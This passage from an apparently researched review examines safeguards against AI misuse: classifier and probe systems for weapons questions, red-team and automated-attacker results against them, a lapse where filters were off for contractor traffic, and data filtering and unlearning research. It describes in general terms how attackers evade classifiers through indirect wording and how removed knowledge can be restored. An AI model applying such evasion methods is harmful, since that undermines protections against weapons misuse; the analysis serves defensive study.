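where τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A position with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without penalty. The scores are also averages over 16 consecutive fragments, so that a single odd word doesn't stop an answer.

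A probe of this kind might help when a model identifies a described target too late to trigger a refusal. The probe reads every layer, and the system can still stop the answer some words after the model identifies the target. Probes that used all the layers performed better than probes that used fewer. But Cunningham and colleagues did not test descriptions separately, so late identification is only one possible reason for the difference.

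The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the classifier and the probe worked better than using either alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, apparently because the two tended to make different mistakes. A classifier uses only the text, while a probe uses the model's internal representation of it. Probes could become more valuable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

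Anthropic tested the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk failure. No approach got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. In a month of real traffic, from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare that 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which overstates the improvement because the earlier figure came from different classifiers and rules. Their own version of the old design flagged 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the exchange classifier. The final system also flagged slightly more traffic than the two designs that preceded it. Its clearest advantage is that it adds about 3.5% as much computing overhead as the old system.

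### Indirect references in the classifier tests

Testers could try anything, and the published totals don't separate approaches that avoided a name from other approaches. The fall in failures therefore doesn't measure transfer. To measure it, Anthropic would have to compare how often the classifier caught the same forbidden questions when worded in the usual terms and when worded as descriptions.

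A company has good reason not to publish such a comparison in detail, because attackers would learn from it which kind of wording worked best. Sharma and colleagues leave out parts of their method for security reasons. Outsiders will probably see only totals, even if the developers know more.

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish these from discussions of energy, medicine or policy. On hundreds of artificial test prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

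Those three figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, but harmful requests are rare in real use. If there were 400 prompts, only about 108 were harmless. Zero false alarms in 108 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, which would be far too high for a system that reads millions of conversations. The announcement does not include the number of harmful prompts that described their subject indirectly, so the 94.8% does not measure transfer to described targets either.

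In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. These false alarms suggest that the subject or its vocabulary could trigger the classifier even when nobody was asking for help with a weapon. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless.

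Reviewing conversations together could also help detect requests that a person splits across several conversations. An exchange classifier can connect a request with its answer, but not with the same person's requests in other conversations. Anthropic plans, by January 2027, to automate investigations that look for patterns across many users, starting with cyberattacks.

### Automated attacks and unfiltered traffic

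Hours of human testing have become less reassuring since January 2026. In October, Anthropic reported that it had compared an automated attacker with the people in its reward programme, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

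Anthropic has not published how much harmful detail either side obtained, so the comparison is better evidence about the attackers than about the classifiers. It means 1,736 hours of human effort may no longer represent what a determined attacker could do. Developers can use the same tools to find weaknesses before release, and the outcome will depend partly on how quickly they retrain.

Classifiers also protect only the traffic that passes through them. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, about 50,000 contractors exchanged some 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while the biology classifiers were off, because a setting marked the traffic as internal. These messages bypassed the classifiers regardless of their wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the lapse from May 2025 to April 2026. The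 larger worry, as thezvi points out, is that there may be other mistakes of the same kind.

The lapse mattered because the knowledge was still in the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. The company treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. It relies on classifiers, control over who gets exemptions, rewards for reporting weaknesses, rapid responses to new attacks and protection of the weights. With these in place, it judges the risk of a catastrophe from such weapons to be low but not negligible.

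### Measuring and removing dangerous knowledge

Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the models themselves. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test of such removal, along with an unlearning method called RMU. Experts wrote the biology part's four-option multiple-choice questions to be harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge, so that a model's score could indicate how much it knew of the material nobody wanted to publish. The biology part also came with 24,453 scientific papers whose content a model should forget and 66,360 whose content it should keep.

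O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer on the test scores 46%, where random guessing would score 25%. A model that knows no biology could therefore appear to know a good deal, and an unlearning method that worked could appear to have failed. They made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other scores the probability of each answer separately, so that the model can't compare them.

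Neither version measures transfer, because each question comes in a single form. Chained questions would be a natural addition, but Shah and colleagues, who used them, warned that their method is hard to apply to specialist knowledge. A model may have learned the name of a technique but be unreliable about everything connected with it. It would then fail a chained question for reasons unrelated to the unlearning.

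### Filtering by term and by meaning

O'Brien and colleagues removed the knowledge before training instead of after it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The filter could select documents by their terms alone, or by terms first and then by meaning.

To build the list of terms, the researchers had a language model extract technical keywords from 15,231 of the papers in the forget set and then check each keyword for relevance to biological risk, which left 6,178 terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The stricter filter discarded the rest, while the other sent them to a classifier that judged what each document was about. The researchers trained this classifier on scientific papers and on versions rewritten as articles,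 lectures and exams, so that it would recognise the subject outside a journal.

The table gives results for four of the models. Random guessing would give 25% on either biology test. The last column shows accuracy on a broad test of school and university subjects.

| Filter in main training | Filter in final phase | Biology, four options shown | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge |
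|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Terms | Terms | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Terms | Terms, then meaning | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Terms, then meaning | Terms, then meaning | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Each of the three filters reduced the model to about chance when it had to judge the answers separately. When the options were shown, the filtered models still did better than chance, perhaps because they could spot a likely answer by its form. On that test, filtering by terms alone removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, and adding the check on meaning throughout made almost no difference.

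The word list worked about as well as a classifier, which seems to contradict the usual objection to word lists. It probably did so because many of its terms are ordinary vocabulary of the field, such as cell types, laboratory methods and parts of the immune system, rather than names of pathogens. Although the filter still depends on wording, an author who described a virus without naming it would still be likely to use two of these terms.

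This breadth causes false alarms. When the researchers tested the list on scientific papers and their rewritten versions, it caught 98.0% of the documents on the target subject, but only 58.3% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. That share fell to 44.0% when they added web documents to the test. A developer can put many of the harmless documents back by also checking meaning.

The list's success rate on web documents is uncertain because the researchers chose these documents from ones the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any. Adding these 1,027 certain successes to the other 9,782 documents, which had a success rate of 98.02%, raises the overall rate to 98.21%, matching the reported 98.2%. The test doesn't measure how many web pages discuss the subject without using two of the terms. The models' low scores suggest that little useful text got through, at least on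 the facts the questions cover.

### What a filtered model can still do

Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to restore than knowledge that unlearning has hidden. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on the forbidden subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million word fragments, and the models were still much more resistant to relearning it than those with safeguards added after training. Earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. It is most useful for models that anyone can download, because users can switch off a separate classifier but can't easily restore the missing knowledge.

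The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. *UnUnlearning*, by Shumailov and colleagues, had predicted this result. These models had mostly never seen the material, so traces of incomplete unlearning cannot explain it. A further safeguard that disrupts the model's hidden states for such text prevented most correct answers, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the text.

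The practical danger depends on how easy the text is to find, and on whether the model can combine several papers or explain them to someone who could not understand them alone. Multiple-choice questions about single summaries do not test any of this, or show whether a larger model could deduce a missing fact from the general biology it retains.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by training the models on papers rewritten to include deliberate errors. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess the answers despite the errors.

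Filtering training data seems to work better for some targets than others. In studies that removed toxic text, the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn rudeness or compliance from almost any text, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents. If they are right, filtering should work for an obscure laboratory technique but much less well for Stephen King, whose books are mentioned in many kinds of text.

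Their models were small and less capable than others of the same size, so the figures may not apply to the leading systems. By August 2025 several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked.

A filtered model can still use information supplied to it, which could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could leave the dangerous material out of training and store it in a separate database that the model can access only when answering trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers, while the same model would have little dangerous knowledge to reveal to anyone else.

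## How far a safeguard should reach, and what that costs

If a developer uses unlearning to remove Stephen King from a model, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*. It should probably still be able to name the novel's hero, Jack Torrance. But a user can identify King by asking about Torrance, so unlearning broad enough to block every indirect question about King may also remove the fact about Torrance.

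Refusals and content filters with a wide reach cause false alarms, such as the refusals in the cyber-defence contest or the 0.05% of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged. With unlearning, the model can also lose knowledge and abilities that nobody meant to remove.

### What belongs to the target

Shah and colleagues argue that users and regulators care whether protected content is inaccessible, however the question is phrased. People often ask chatbots indirect questions, so Shah and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if a slightly different question brings the answer back. Choi and colleagues, however, say it is debatable how many hops a model should forget, and whether it should forget some multi-hop knowledge at all. They warn that because all knowledge may be linked, trying to train every chain out of a model could be catastrophic.

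These positions conflict less than they seem to. Shah and colleagues are mainly concerned with different ways of asking for the same fact. If a model should not say who wrote *The Shining*, it should not say who wrote the book about Jack Torrance either. Choi and colleagues' doubt is about other facts that depend on the forgotten one. A model that has forgotten that a certain rugby team comes from France could reasonably still know that the team is European, but under their test, answering "Europe" counts as a failure to forget. The principle that protected content must be inaccessible doesn't settle whether the continent is protected.

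A limit on the number of hops would be a crude solution. If every item in Shah and colleagues' graphs had as many direct links as the average famous person, and none overlapped, three hops would reach about 190,000 items. Choi and colleagues never tried to remove a fact that more than two of their multi-hop questions relied on, so they did not test the facts whose removal would probably do the most damage.

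Shah and colleagues use the model's relevance ratings to decide which facts to forget along with Stephen King. Their examples include the name of King's wife, although this is also a fact about Tabitha King. They acknowledge that the method is not enough when the material to forget and the material to keep overlap heavily, as with the Harry Potter books and fan pages about them. In such cases, someone has to consult outside sources or decide by hand.

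The purpose of a request is probably a better guide than distance to how far a safeguard should reach. A request to remove someone's home address should cover every way of finding the address, but it is no reason to forget that person's books.

### Losses near the target

Shah and colleagues measured unintended forgetting by testing facts one and two steps away from the target, such as the hero of *The Shining* (one step) and the hero's occupation (two steps). They also tested whether the model could still apply common relations, such as "lives in" or "has spouse", to distant or unrelated subjects. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. Lower is better in the last column, which averages the one-, two- and three-hop questions about the target.

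| | One step away | Two steps away | Common relations | Forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.9% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 93.3% |
| Average of twelve methods | 61.7% | 67.7% | 76.5% | 27.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 24.8% |
| Gradient ascent with training on facts to keep | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.2% | 26.7% |
| In-context unlearning | 34.2% | 52.5% | 93.4% | 20.8% |
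| ULD | 74.2% | 78.8% | 86.1% | 19.3% |
| Task vectors | 77.2% | 81.7% | 87.9% | 42.3% |

On average, the model lost 38% of its accuracy one step from the target and 31% two steps away. It also lost 23% on common relations, so more than half of the loss near the target may be general damage. Average losses were similar for the two other models and for the invented authors in TOFU, at 39% to 41% one step away and 33% to 35% two steps away.

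In-context unlearning had the most uneven effect. It left common relations almost intact, but accuracy one step away from the target fell to about a third. An instruction to forget a novelist could easily stop a model from discussing the novelist's characters.

Removing more of the facts meant to be forgotten did not always reduce retention of other facts. ULD left the fewest of the targeted facts accessible and had the second-highest average retention, after task vectors. For gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, adding training on the facts meant to be kept increased average retention by 15 to 21 percentage points, while accuracy on the targeted facts rose by no more than 2.5 points.

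That seems like a good trade-off, but the test may make it look better than it is. Shah and colleagues took the protective training text from Wikipedia pages linked from the target's page. These pages cover many of the same topics as the retention questions, which may be why gradient ascent with protection did slightly better one step from the target than two steps away. Protection could work less well for related facts that a developer did not think to include.

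The way researchers combine forgetting and retention into one score also involves a judgment about scope. If F is accuracy on forgotten facts and R is average retention, Shah and colleagues' overall score is

score = 2(1 − F)R ÷ ((1 − F) + R)

This score is the harmonic mean, which gives the two goals equal weight and is low if either is low. Task vectors score 67.8% and plain gradient ascent 62.3%. But the model still answers 42.3% of the questions it was meant to forget after task vectors, compared with 24.8% after gradient ascent, so a privacy regulator might well prefer gradient ascent.

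### Losses in general ability

Some unlearning damages more than just neighbouring facts. Qian and colleagues compared their six methods on forget quality, resistance to attempts to recover the knowledge, and general reasoning. They measured reasoning with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems that includes arithmetic and logic, and reported the score as a share of the original model's.

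On Llama, with questions based on MQuAKE, they report that PALU had the highest forget quality, 93.0%, but kept only 49.9% of the reasoning score. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but, by their account, failed to remove the target knowledge effectively. Task vectors fell in between. No method did well on all three goals with any of the three models.

The contrast between PALU and RMU is less reliable than it seems, because the 93.0% conflicts with PALU's scores by question type. Averaged over the benchmark's direct questions and six types of reasoning, forget quality on Llama was 71% for gradient ascent, 46% for RMU and 37% for PALU. By these figures, RMU did better than PALU on both forgetting and reasoning. The halved reasoning score is still evidence that unlearning can do serious damage, but comparing these two methods does not establish that better forgetting caused it.

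A model can also do much worse on one test while its average score falls only slightly. Choi and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama forget 523 facts, while also training it on facts to keep. Its average score on eight general tests fell from 64.7% to 60.6%, but its accuracy on one common-sense test fell from 77.1% to 59.3%. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose by about six points.

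### Checking every link in a question

Choi and colleagues propose a remedy called MUNCH, which leaves the unlearned model as it is and adds a check around it. The check has four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits a multi-hop question into single questions. For example, a question about the birthplace of the author of *The Shining* becomes one about who the author is and another about where that person was born.
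2. The original model, from before the unlearning, answers the questions in order.
3. The unlearned model scores each answer for uncertainty.
4. If any score exceeds a threshold, the system replies that it does not know. Otherwise it gives the last answer.

The score is

uncertainty = −Σ log p

where p is the probability that the unlearned model gives to each word fragment of the original model's answer, and the sum runs over the fragments. Unlearning makes forgotten answers improbable, so "Stephen King" should get a high score. A question about the novel's hero does not need the author's name and should pass. MUNCH therefore applies a definite rule about scope, declining any question in which a forgotten fact is one of the links. It also declines the question about the rugby team's continent, which Choi and colleagues count as a success.

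The table gives accuracy on multi-hop questions for Llama. Both unlearning methods include training on facts to keep.

| | Questions that use a forgotten fact | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| Gradient ascent with MUNCH | 6.8% | 80.5% |
| NPO | 90.0% | 95.4% |
| NPO with MUNCH | 7.4% | 86.2% |

With gradient ascent, MUNCH raised forget quality from 10% to 93% on questions that use a forgotten fact, but it also lowered the model's score on other questions by 12.5 points. Across the three unlearning methods and three sizes of forget set that the researchers tried on Llama, this drop ranged from 9 to 24 points.

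Longer questions should be wrongly declined more often, because one false alarm is enough to block the answer. The other questions averaged 2.4 hops, so if false alarms at each hop were independent and explained the whole loss with gradient ascent, the false alarm rate would be about 6% per hop. At that rate, MUNCH would wrongly decline about a quarter of five-hop questions.

In practice MUNCH is a content filter, because it relies on the original model, which still has all the facts it was supposed to forget. MUNCH also stores those facts in a separate memory, so that it can recognise similar questions without calculating a score. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not erase multi-hop knowledge from the model. It would not satisfy noyb, which argues that hiding data from users is different from deleting it, and it cannot protect a model that people download and run without the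 check.

The test also favoured MUNCH. The multi-hop questions came from the same MQuAKE facts as the forget set, so one of the single questions would usually match a stored fact closely. The researchers also used the forget set to choose the threshold. They did not test aliases or reversed questions, so it is unclear how well the check would recognise a forgotten fact in a different form.

### Training on neighbouring facts

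Dahal and colleagues try to set the boundary during unlearning itself. Their method, NEDS, looks up facts that are connected to the target and similar in meaning, and normally uses the ten closest. It then makes the target answer less probable with NPO while training the model to keep its answers about the neighbours:

total loss = NPO loss on the target + λ × Σ w × (−log p)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer about a neighbour, w is that neighbour's weight, and λ sets how much protecting neighbours matters relative to forgetting. The aim is to keep a model from forgetting, for example, someone's profession when it unlearns their date of birth.

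The results differed by model. On Llama 3 8B, the removal score for multi-hop questions rose from 0.406 with NPO alone to 1.000 with NEDS, where 1 means no part of the answer remains in the reply. But the retention score, which covers facts the model should keep, fell from 0.938 to 0.698, slightly below its level before unlearning. On Mistral 7B, NPO alone had already removed almost everything the multi-hop questions could detect, and NEDS instead raised the retention score from 0.717 to 0.839. The researchers used a learning rate five times higher for NEDS on Llama than on Mistral, which may explain the more aggressive forgetting on Llama.

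NEDS's test of indirect references was fairer than MUNCH's, because NEDS's training included none of the indirect questions in the test. Its retention test was easier, because it excluded any fact that might lead back to the target. If the model had to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, for example, the test could ask about Germany but not about where he received the prize. The retention test therefore provides little evidence about the borderline facts on which people would disagree.

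On Jin and colleagues' benchmark, NEDS was not selective. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 50.9% on the facts to forget and from 90.7% to 57.7% on neighbouring facts, a relative loss of 36% in both cases. NPO removed much less, lowering accuracy on the target facts to 69.7%, but accuracy on neighbouring facts stayed at 86.7%. Dahal and colleagues attribute the loss on neighbouring facts under NEDS to their close ties to the target. But for this test they replaced the neighbouring facts in training with general questions from the benchmark, so the main protective step was missing.

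They also tested whether NEDS needs the right neighbours by replacing up to 80% of them with random, distant items. Retention barely changed, from 0.882 to 0.894. The researchers interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that any extra training would protect the model as well. We can't tell from this test which explanation is right, because the model forgot very little even with the correct neighbours. Its removal score on direct questions was only 0.062.

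The researchers' claim that NEDS removes the knowledge is also doubtful. On direct questions, Llama's average probability for the forgotten answers fell only from 0.943 to 0.786, even though those answers no longer appeared in its replies. This average may exaggerate how much knowledge remains, because it covers every fragment of an answer, and later fragments are easy to predict once the first is given. Still, the probability would probably have fallen further if the model had lost the facts.

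### Preparing a model before anyone asks it to forget

A developer can also make later unlearning easier by changing the training text. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught three small models facts about invented people, using versions of Eval-DU and TOFU. They stated each fact in one wording or in three, then tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors.

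As unlearning becomes stronger, they plot the share of knowledge the model retains about facts it should keep against the share it retains about facts it should forget. Their score is the area under this curve. A score of 0.5 means that the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and a higher score means that the unlearning is more selective. The table gives results for gradient ascent on the Eval-DU facts.

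| How the training text stated the facts | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording each | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Three wordings, only for facts to forget | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings, only for facts to keep | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Three wordings for all facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Mixed in paragraphs, some facts removed | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Mixed in paragraphs, whole people removed | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
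| In paragraphs with a sentence per fact, some facts removed | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Training a model on several wordings of a fact makes the fact harder to remove, presumably because the model has learned it more thoroughly. Varied wording also makes it easier to keep the facts that should stay, and when every fact had three wordings, this benefit was slightly larger than the harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied text leads a model to store knowledge in a more structured way, but they did not look inside the models to check.

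Over 20 combinations of model, dataset and unlearning method, giving all facts three wordings raised the score by an average of only 0.03, and never by more than 0.06. With or without the three wordings, unlearning removed most of the knowledge worth keeping. On Llama with the Eval-DU facts, the average probability of a correct completion was about 0.68 after training with three wordings. By the time unlearning had reduced it to 0.1 for the facts to be forgotten, it had fallen to between 0.15 and 0.25 for the facts to be kept.

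Wu and colleagues tested wordings that the model had not seen during training or unlearning, but these were paraphrases of the same fact, such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They did not use aliases or multi-hop questions, and they did not repeat Eval-DU's original test of whether a removed fact can still be deduced. Varied training text may therefore make unlearning more selective without making it transfer better to indirect references.

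When a paragraph mixed several facts about a person, unlearning only some of them was hardly more selective than chance. Unlearning everything about the person worked better, so a narrow request can be harder to carry out than a broad one. Wu and colleagues mention celebrities who might want a model to forget family details from their Wikipedia pages, while others would want it to keep them. Putting each fact in a separate sentence made unlearning more selective for all three models, but a developer would have to do this before knowing what anyone will ask to remove.
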